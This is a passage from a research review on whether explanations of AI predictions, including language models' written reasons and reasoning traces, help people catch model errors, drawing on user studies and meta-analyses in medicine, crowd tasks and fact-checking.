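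The researchers then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants again rated a dog-breed model from 1 to 5. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV, influential training examples, or predictions alone. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines in advance, such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings.

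| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning, and that with a warning only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model. The table supports a slightly more favorable reading. Even without a warning, people with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, whereas people with predictions alone rated the two the same. The explanations made people hesitate, but their median rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and an auditor who neither approves nor rejects a faulty model doesn't protect anyone from it.

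TCAV probably worked best with a warning because it shows users how heavily the prediction depends on a tag, so they don't have to interpret a bright patch in the corner of a picture. However, someone has to think of testing for the tag first. Instead of using an explanation, that person could add the tag to some pictures and count how many predictions change, as the researchers did to compute the spurious score.

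*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. It proposes scoring types of explanation by how well they could reveal such a cue. An auditor might still not act on an explanation that scored well.

### Clinicians with a biased model

A doctor has a narrower job than an auditor because she decides about one patient at a time, and she usually has information besides the model's prediction. In a randomized experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would help hospital clinicians notice that a model was biased.

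According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states took part. Each read nine descriptions of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

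Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarizes results for clinicians who saw some predictions from a sound model and others from a systematically biased one. With the sound model's predictions and explanations, they were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than at baseline. With the biased model's predictions, they were 11.3 points less accurate, and explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

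The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly showed the biased models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician should know that bone density has no bearing on whether someone has pneumonia. The participants had medical knowledge that laypeople lack, but they still did not recover from the bad advice.

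This is stronger evidence than the pneumonia case because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations and could count the mistakes. However, the evidence covers only one kind of explanation, and the clinicians were reading descriptions in a survey rather than treating patients. They may have been less careful than they would be on a ward, though a ward also has more distractions. Each clinician saw few predictions, so had little chance to notice that the bias was systematic.

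The 4.4-point gain with the sound model does not show that explanations helped either, because clinicians were given its predictions and explanations together. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study that separates the two effects. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without a model, then with its predictions, and finally with SmoothGrad heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% when the heatmaps were added. The second increase was not statistically significant, even though any benefit from practice would have favored the heatmaps, which came last.

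The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for understandability and trust, but it did not test whether the heatmaps improved their decisions.

In a more favourable result, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations made decisions more accurate, but all the advice in the study was correct. Under those conditions, an explanation that simply persuaded people to agree with the model would improve their accuracy. The paper acknowledges that a real system would give some incorrect advice, and that agreeing with it has different implications. The result is therefore consistent with Jabbour and colleagues' finding, and the same explanations could have both effects in one hospital.

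### Checking a model once or using it every day

The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study mostly missed a fault much like the one the researchers caught in the 1990s. In both cases, a model predicted illness from a pattern that was no basis for a medical decision. The two groups had different jobs, which may matter more than how much they knew.

The researchers read a statement about every patient with asthma, whereas a clinician saw an explanation of a prediction for one patient. Low bone density might look like a harmless extra detail in a single case, especially if the diagnosis seems plausible. The clinician would have to compare several patients to see that the model treats old people differently, and nobody had asked her to do that.

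A reviewer also has to notice a fault only once. Suppose a model gives bad advice about 1,000 patients a year, and clinicians who see an explanation catch the mistake 60% of the time. They will still miss 400. If a reviewer finds the pattern and someone fixes the model before the hospital starts using it, all 1,000 patients benefit. A reviewer is therefore worth having even with a fairly low chance of success, as long as the hospital doesn't assume the model is safe because the reviewer found nothing.

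Time and technical training are not enough, though. Kaur and colleagues' data scientists had both, and they missed most of the planted problems they could have found in the charts. One of them said the charts "are made to make me think fast", although every detail required slow thought. Another difference is that the reviewers of the pneumonia model knew what normally happens to patients with asthma, so the rule surprised them, but a spike at age 38 is surprising only to someone who stops to ask why a person of 38 should earn more than one of 37 or 39.

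None of these studies had the same people do both jobs, so their results can't separate the effects of expertise, time and type of task. Researchers could separate them by showing one group of clinicians a biased model's explanations for a hundred patients at once and asking whether they would approve it for use. A second group would see the same explanations one patient at a time while making diagnoses. If the first group spotted the bias much more often, hospitals would have a good reason to use explanations when approving models instead of during diagnosis.

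## Do explanations make AI-assisted decisions more accurate?

People usually add explanations to a model's advice to improve decisions, and the obvious measure is the share of decisions that are correct. That share can stay the same while people catch fewer of the model's mistakes, as in the earlier example of doctors diagnosing 100 patients. Whether it stays the same depends on how often the model is right.

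Suppose a model gives advice on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, a person follows 90% of the right advice and overrides 30% of the wrong advice. The person makes 78 correct decisions, 72 where the model was right and 6 where it was wrong. With explanations, the person follows 95% of the right advice but overrides only 10% of the wrong advice. The person again makes 78 correct decisions, 76 where the model was right and 2 where it was wrong.

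The number of wrong decisions is 22 with or without explanations, but explanations raise the number that come from the model from 14 to 18. A model can repeat the same mistake for every patient over 80, while a person's own mistakes may be scattered. If a hospital keeps a clinician in charge mainly to catch such repeated mistakes, the explanations have made her worse at that job.

The general formula is

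accuracy = p × f + (1 − p) × c,

where p is the share of advice that is right, f is the share of right advice that the person follows, and c is the share of wrong advice that the person corrects. In the example, f rises by 5 points and c falls by 20. The two changes cancel out only because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice. The table shows what the same change in behaviour would do with better and worse models.

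| Cases where the advice is right | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Mistakes caught without | Mistakes caught with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 66% | 61% | 12 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| 80 of 100 | 78% | 78% | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 90 of 100 | 84% | 86.5% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 100 of 100 | 90% | 95% | n/a | n/a |

An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with the model will therefore look helpful in any experiment where the model is good enough. The strep throat study, in which all the advice was correct, corresponds to the last row.

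### When the person and the model are evenly matched

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight tasks on which other researchers had reported that explained advice made people more accurate. On every task, the model alone was more accurate than people who had its advice. For example, people who had to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Participants in such a study can improve a great deal just by agreeing with the model more often.

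The researchers wanted tasks on which a person and a model together could do better than either alone, which they call complementary performance. They chose three that need no special training: judging whether a beer review is positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They selected cases so that the model was about as accurate as people were in pilot studies. On the reviews, the model was right 84% of the time and people 85% to 87%. On the LSAT questions, the model was right 65% of the time and people 67%.

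The studies involved 1,626 crowd workers, with about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone. Everyone else saw the model's prediction and its confidence, expressed as a percentage, and most also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- highlighted words or a written argument supporting the model's answer;
- the same for the model's two most likely answers, so that readers also saw the case against its choice;
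- an adaptive version, which supported one answer when the model was confident and two when it was not.

For the reviews, LIME chose which words to highlight, and in another condition one of the researchers chose them by hand. For the LSAT, no automatic method gave reasonable explanations, so the researchers shortened those in a preparation book. The book explained only the correct answers, so the researchers wrote the arguments for the wrong ones. When the model was wrong, participants therefore read an argument that a researcher had written for a wrong answer.

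Participants learned after each review whether they had been right. They earned a bonus for each correct answer and a larger one if they got more than 90% of the reviews right. They could not reach 90% by copying the model, which was right 84% of the time.

In every task, people working with the model were more accurate than either alone, with or without explanations. But no kind of explanation made them significantly more accurate than seeing only the model's prediction and confidence. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the model alone 84%, and people who saw its prediction and confidence 89%. With highlighted words supporting the model's answer, people were right 88% of the time, not significantly different from 89% (p = 0.24). The differences on book reviews (p = 0.22) and LSAT questions (p = 0.64) were not significant either, and hand-picked highlights did no better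 than LIME's.

Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern as in the worked example. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct. This is the study's most important result, but not its best supported. The researchers report significance tests for overall accuracy, but not for this split, and each set of reviews contained only eight wrong predictions.

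Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes and learned to distrust the model. In this task, 30% of participants said they had mostly ignored the model, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. However, Bansal and colleagues also describe the model's errors on book reviews as closely correlated with people's own, which is hard to reconcile with that suggestion.

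The model's confidence was a hard baseline for explanations to beat. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the model's eight mistakes were among the 25 predictions with the lowest confidence, so people could already use the percentage on the screen to see where to be careful. The researchers had also adjusted the review model's scores to match its real error rate more closely. Explanations might add more where a model's confidence is less informative.

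The adaptive explanations made people less inclined to agree with low-confidence predictions, but did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. Most of the AI's mistakes were among the 25 low-confidence predictions, but 18 of those 25 were right, so someone who became equally suspicious of all 25 would reject more correct predictions than incorrect ones.

People still liked some of the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked adaptive version said the model's assistance helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence. Some participants said they used the highlights to read faster. A company that pays reviewers by the hour might value faster reading, but the researchers only measured whether decisions were right.

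### Better than no AI, or better than predictions alone?

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments. Since the experiments use different tasks, the analyst first converts each result into a standardized mean difference. This is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.5 means that the average person in the better group would outscore about 69% of the other group. With a difference of 0.1, that person would outscore about 54%.

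Three meta-analyses have pooled classification experiments. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues found nine suitable articles for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022). Haag used 14 articles for a workshop paper, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), and 27 articles with 33 studies for its successor, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026). The table gives the pooled differences, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

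| Meta-analysis | Explained advice compared with no AI | Explained advice compared with predictions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The first column shows that people make better decisions with explained advice than with no AI. Only the second column isolates the effect of the explanations, which is very small. On the beer reviews, where individual accuracy varied by five or six points, a difference of 0.09 would be about half a percentage point.

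The later analyses reuse some of the earlier experiments, so the three rows are not independent confirmations. The estimate for explanations barely changed as the evidence grew, but the interval narrowed, and in 2026 it excluded zero for the first time (p = 0.02). The 2026 estimate is based on 7,706 participants, and the 2022 estimate on 999 observations.

Some experiments compare people who decide with no AI, with AI predictions, or with both predictions and explanations, so they can measure the effects of predictions and explanations separately. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) did this with two-way decisions about real data in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* The predictions tended to make decisions more accurate, but adding explanations had no specific benefit.

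The meta-analyses define explanations differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a form of explained advice, so they included the group that Bansal and colleagues used as their baseline among the explained groups. Haag treated a prediction with a confidence score as AI advice without an explanation. Haag's second comparison is therefore closer to the usual meaning of "explanation", but its baseline was a prediction with a confidence score in some experiments and a prediction alone in others.

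All three analyses measured the overall share of correct decisions. A difference close to zero therefore does not rule out the loss in the worked example, where people caught a third as many mistakes but were just as accurate overall.

### Weaker studies found larger gains

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, using a standard checklist for randomized trials. Studies lost marks if, for example, they gave no details of how people were assigned to groups, or if they excluded participants afterwards. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

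Explanations improved on AI predictions by 0.05 in the low-risk studies (not significant, p = 0.38) and by 0.28 in the high-risk studies (p < 0.01). The estimate for the middle group was 0.11. Haag describes this as significant (p = 0.02) but gives an interval of −0.04 to 0.25, which includes zero, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. The three groups differed significantly overall (p = 0.02). Without the four high-risk studies, the pooled benefit of explanations fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (−0.01 to 0.15, p = 0.06).

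The comparison with no AI did not follow this pattern, since the advantage was larger in low-risk studies (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37). The benefit of AI help therefore seems reliable, but much of the small extra benefit of explanations may come from weak experiments.

The kind of explanation did not make a clear difference. Compared with predictions alone, feature attributions improved performance by 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19), example-based explanations by 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27), and counterfactuals by −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the result for feature attributions is significant on its own, but a direct test found no significant difference between the three kinds (p = 0.49). The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include a useful benefit or a noticeable harm, so the evidence doesn't show that all kinds of explanation work equally well.

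### Puzzles in three stages

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that followed the same people through each decision, whereas a meta-analysis compares different groups. In each visual puzzle, 27 master's students chose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. They first answered alone, then saw the model's answer and could change their own, and finally saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was either a heatmap or a few lines of text written by a language model. At each step, participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

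| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People's accuracy rose significantly after they saw the prediction (p < 0.001) but did not rise further after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose significantly only after the explanation (p = 0.010). However, no participant saw a puzzle a third time without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from thinking about the puzzle for longer.

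Cohen and colleagues also found that explanations made almost no difference to participants' accuracy, whether the model was right or wrong. When the model was wrong, participants were right 33.67% of the time both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%, or three fewer correct answers out of 108. This does not match the increase in acceptance that Bansal and colleagues observed, but with 27 participants, Cohen and colleagues' study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

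In a second experiment, the researchers divided 100 new participants into five groups and gave them ten hard puzzles, of which the model got six right. People working alone were right 24.6% of the time. The four groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them.

Two of those groups resemble the worked example. People who read a language model's explanation followed 84.2% of the right predictions but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones. People who saw a model's probability for each option followed 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. By the formula above, the second group's accuracy was only modestly higher, at 60.5% compared with 57%, even though it corrected mistakes at more than twice the rate. However, the two groups got their advice from different models, and the differences in correction across all four groups were not quite statistically significant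 (p = 0.055).

### Cars above or below $15,000

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) investigated why explanations might make people accept bad advice. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made an initial judgment, saw a model's recommendation and then made a final decision. For 102 of them, the recommendation came with a SHAP chart. The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time, no better than guessing.

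The researchers counted how often right advice led participants to correct a wrong judgment, and how often wrong advice led them to abandon a right one. Across both groups, participants switched from wrong to right 0.6 times on average and from right to wrong 1.0 times, so the advice made their judgments less accurate overall.

After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the model seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who had seen the charts found the model more transparent (p = 0.006). Participants who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. When the researchers accounted for these attitudes, perceived transparency was associated with fewer harmful switches (p = 0.045). They conclude that explanations help people notice bad advice but also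 encourage them to trust the model and shift responsibility to it.

The experiment only partly supports this account. The researchers randomly assigned the charts, but not the feelings of transparency, trust or responsibility. Someone who had gone along with the model 12 times might afterwards say that it seemed competent, so the behaviour would have caused the trust. The protective effect of transparency is especially doubtful because it appears only after the statistical adjustment. Without the adjustment, people who found the model more transparent made harmful switches slightly more often.

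Because participants were randomly assigned, the two groups can be compared directly. Based on the correlations in the paper, people with charts made on average about 0.3 more harmful switches over the 12 cars, and 0.1 more helpful ones. With 200 participants, neither difference is statistically significant (p is about 0.14 for the harmful switches). The result leans towards over-reliance, but this experiment alone does not establish it.

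### Do averages hide the tasks where explanations help?

Haag argues that the value of an explanation depends on the task, as do Cohen and colleagues. Haag draws on cognitive fit theory, the idea that people perform better when information is presented in a way that suits the mental work they have to do. On this view, an average effect near zero may combine tasks where explanations help with tasks where they do harm, and designers should fit explanations to the task rather than give up on them.

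The results vary between experiments. Schemmer and colleagues compared explanations with predictions alone and estimated that the true effect in another experiment would likely fall between −0.59 and 0.74 (the prediction interval), which ranges from considerable harm to considerable benefit. In Haag's larger collection, about half of the variation between results was beyond what chance would explain. Most of that excess came from five of the 68 comparisons, and without them the average benefit was still only 0.10. This suggests that explanations made a similar, small difference in most of these experiments, although removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike.

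Predicting which tasks will benefit is harder. Schemmer and colleagues found that human-AI decision-making worked better with text than with tabular data, but they did not isolate what explanations add to predictions. Haag found that the studies' risk of bias partly accounted for the differences in their results, while the type of explanation did not. Cognitive fit, meaning how well an explanation suits its task, might also account for some of the variation, but Haag did not measure it and nobody has tested it across these studies.

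An apparent difference between two tasks could also come from a difference in the accuracy of the models used. As the worked example shows, the same increase in agreement with the model raises people's accuracy if the model is good and lowers it if the model is poor. Haag says the meta-analysis could not examine the influence of prediction accuracy, partly because many studies did not report the necessary details.

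The best evidence that explanations can help with some tasks comes from Cohen and colleagues' third experiment, which used LSAT questions. Eighty students each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right about six of them.

| What participants saw | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
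| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations followed more of its good advice and corrected more of its bad advice. They were significantly more accurate than every other group (p < 0.001) and were the only group to exceed the model's own accuracy of 60%. This is what appropriate reliance would look like, since simply agreeing with the model more often would not lead people to correct more of its bad advice. The researchers suggest that written reasons suit a verbal task better than a visual one, though the model and the quality of the explanations also differed between the two tasks.

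Each group had only 20 people, and all answered the same ten questions, so the result may depend on the four the model got wrong. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for the correction of mistakes, which suggests a copying error. Even with the most helpful explanations tested, participants left more than half of the model's wrong answers uncorrected.

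## Do a language model's written reasons help readers spot its errors?

Students in Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment followed more of a model's good advice and corrected more of its bad advice when they could read its explanations. But in most larger experiments on other tasks, people who read a model's reasons tended to accept more of its right answers while catching no more of its wrong ones, and sometimes fewer.

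### Reasons are part of the output

A language model's written reasons are text that it generates along with its answer, whereas the weight on bathrooms in the apartment experiments was part of the calculation that produced the price. If someone asks whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, a chatbot will usually say no and add a few sentences about the two populations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) calls such sentences an explanation because they support the answer, without assuming that they show how the model reached it. But when the researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT, many took its supporting details as a fairly faithful account of how it had reached its answer. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed.

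A reasoning model can answer correctly after writing an invalid trace. Its trace looks more like an internal record because the model writes it before answering and can draw on it for the answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 on artificial school maths problems in which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had the right form and correct arithmetic, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. The researchers did not measure whether the traces matched the models' internal computation, and much larger models may behave differently.

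A model's written reasons can be useful even if they don't describe how it computed its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness and faithfulness as separate qualities. The population figures for Brazil, for example, let a reader check the answer whether or not the model used them. Only experiments on people can show whether readers do check it.

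### Plain and persuasive explanations

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge cases from a table of facts. Half judged whether students had passed a course, and the other half whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction that GPT-4o had made in March 2025. One group saw only the prediction. Three others also saw an explanation, which the researchers had prompted the model to make neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive, depending on the group. The text appeared word by word, partly to make people read it. After each of 20 cases, participants learned whether they had been right.

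The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the model more and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). People did follow the model more often when they saw an explanation, but the neutral version had the clearest effect (p = 0.03 compared with predictions alone). People seemed to follow the model less with the extremely persuasive version than with the milder ones. Its exaggerated and manipulative language may have put readers off, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of persuasiveness.

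GPT-4o was right in 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the data and the prompt, so more agreement with it should have raised accuracy a little. But Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased agreement with its wrong predictions at least as much as with its right ones. People who saw only the predictions were better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but its result matches what Bansal and colleagues saw with beer reviews and LSAT questions.

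People also took much longer to decide after reading extremely persuasive explanations, even though the timer started only when the whole text was on the screen. The delay varied so much from person to person that its size is uncertain. About 23% of the people who read either kind of persuasive explanation were more accurate than the model, compared with about 31% of the others, but this difference was not significant.

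### Does more agreement with a good model count as help?

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that explanations made people more accurate. They used GPT-5.1 to judge whether used cars on a German website were reasonably priced or overpriced, and three car experts decided the correct answers. The 240 participants had all bought or assessed used cars before, but none did so professionally. Each judged 16 cars from photographs, specifications and the model's advice, which was right for 75% of the cars in the collection. Half also read the model's explanations.

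People followed 69.9% of the right advice without explanations and 74.6% with them (p = 0.007). They corrected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.515).

Suppose the model gives right advice on 75 of 100 cars. At these rates, people without explanations follow 52 of the 75 right recommendations and correct 10 of the 25 wrong ones, so they judge 62 cars correctly. People with explanations follow 56 and correct 9, for a total of 65. The gain of three cars is small but useful, and it is statistically borderline. The preregistered one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.025, but the 95% confidence interval just reaches zero.

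Explanations would not help a company that employs people to catch the model's mistakes, because those people would miss about six in ten wrong recommendations with or without them. The researchers also found no significant improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong (p = 0.404). Mishra and colleagues report an increase in "appropriate reliance", but they measure it by the share of correct decisions, which rose even though people overrode no more of the bad advice. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have judged 75 cars correctly, ten more than the people who read the explanations.

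The experiment also varied how many of the model's judgments participants saw. GPT-5.1 had judged each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone, and from both together. Some participants saw all three judgments, and others saw only the combined one. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined judgment was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate judgments agreed. Participants therefore could not use agreement to tell whether the combined judgment was right.

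Participants still took agreement between the model's two judgments as confirmation. When the judgments agreed, people who saw them followed right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but corrected wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the judgments conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Two opinions from the same model may rest on the same mistaken assumption about a car, so they are weaker evidence than two opinions from different experts. Participants also never learned the correct answers, so they could not find out that agreement was no sign of correct advice.

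### Missing steps are the hardest to notice

People may accept a wrong answer because they overlook the flaw in its reasons, or because they see the flaw and don't mind it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked readers directly. They recruited 800 people through Mechanical Turk and gave each one a single moral situation, consisting of a picture and a short text, with step-by-step reasoning by GPT-4V about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had planted one of three errors:

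- an omission, which removed a premise or a step that the conclusion needed;
- a contradiction, which made one part of the reasoning conflict with another;
- a hallucination, which added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the model's judgment and how much they would trust the model with similar judgments.

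| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers missed omissions most often, probably because an omission gives them no statement to object to. In a hypothetical example, a model might say it is acceptable to take a bicycle from outside a shop without mentioning that the picture shows a cut lock. The 39.4% figure probably overstates readers' ability to spot errors, since some people also reported errors in sound reasoning. The researchers had also told everyone to look for an error, an instruction that chatbot users don't normally get.

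Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six models that handle both pictures and text. When such models tried to detect errors themselves, they caught contradictions and hallucinations well but, like people, caught omissions much less reliably. Tools that mark suspect steps in a trace may therefore miss the errors that readers most need help with.

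Participants who agreed with the model's judgment were much more likely to trust it (correlation 0.82). Those who agreed were less likely to have reported an error (−0.29), as were those who trusted it (−0.45). Park and colleagues conclude that trust mainly reflects agreement with the judgment, and that people who agree examine the reasoning less. But the correlations would look the same if noticing an error led people to disagree. Participants also rated agreement and trust one after the other, which may have made the two answers more alike.

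The errors were assigned at random, so the averages in the table are better evidence of cause and effect. Contradictions and hallucinations lowered trust by about a point, and omissions lowered it by less than half a point. This suggests that readers trust a model less when they notice flaws in its reasoning, but that they miss many flaws.

The researchers also varied the tone, using phrases such as "without doubt" in some versions and words such as "perhaps" in others. Compared with a neutral tone, a confident one cut the odds of people reporting an error by about 40%, but did not noticeably change their agreement or trust. A reader who asks a model to sound more decisive may therefore be less likely to notice its mistakes, even without trusting it more.

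### Guessing which step mattered

An engineer reading a model's reasoning trace often wants to find the source of a mistake, which requires working out which earlier steps influenced later ones. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can do this, using traces from the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on simple maths problems.

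The researchers deleted one sentence from a trace and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the deleted one had influenced it. They fixed the model's settings so that chance could not cause the change, and used another language model to compare the two versions. Each of 80 university graduates then answered 50 questions. For each question, they saw a trace, a target sentence, four earlier sentences and the beginning of the target's new version. They had to choose the earlier sentence whose removal had changed the target.

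In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to write about what it should find first instead of stating the length of a sprint. Removing the option that looks like the obvious choice, an earlier sentence that repeated the numbers in the problem, had no effect, presumably because the numbers were still in the problem itself.

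Participants were right 29% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, even though high scorers earned a bonus. Their level of education and experience with AI made no difference. On questions where at least half of them chose the same option, the most popular option was right only 40% or 42% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Readers evidently shared an interpretation of the trace that did not match what the model had done.

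The test defines influence narrowly, counting a step as important if deleting it changes the next thing the model writes, even if the final answer would have stayed the same. The models also solved every problem correctly, so there were no mistakes to find. Someone who fails this test might still notice that a trace adds two numbers wrongly. Levy and colleagues' result is a reason for caution when using a trace to diagnose why a model went wrong, but it offers little evidence about how well people can check whether each step is true.

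### When reasons contradict the answer

After watching people use ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. GPT-4o wrote Theta's answers and explanations. Depending on the question, participants saw the answer alone or with an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

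| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Without sources, explanations led people to accept more right answers but reject fewer wrong ones. Participants accepted many wrong answers in every condition, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own.

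Some explanations contained contradictions that could help readers catch the mistake. For one question, Theta's explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share only about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People rejected those answers 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent (p = 0.002). The contradictions arose naturally and involved only three questions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

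About 70% of people still accepted the wrong answer when the reasoning contained a contradiction. In Park and colleagues' experiment, 69% of people noticed a contradiction when asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The figures are only roughly comparable because the tasks differed. They suggest that many readers could spot a contradiction but don't look for one.

### Showing the sources

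Sources were the only addition in Kim and colleagues' experiment that clearly improved people's responses to both right and wrong answers. Yet people opened a link on only 26% of the occasions when links were available, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. Those who opened a link rejected 37.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links and didn't open them, and spent about twice as long on the question. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference in rejection rates may come from those who clicked already being more careful or suspicious.

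The links led to real, mostly accurate pages even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a reader who followed one could find the correct information. Chatbots sometimes cite pages that do not exist or do not support their claims, and Kim and colleagues warn that such links might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the model is right. In the experiment, the model was right half the time, and people decided correctly 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with both. If they behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would decide correctly 69.2% of the time with sources alone and 74.2% with both. The explanation would then make people more accurate overall, although they would catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

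People read much more of the evidence when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess a model's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as was used to build it. The model was Qwen2.5-14B, which is mid-sized and which anyone can download. For each claim, participants saw the model's verdict and how certain it was, as a percentage, and could click to open two short documents that the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

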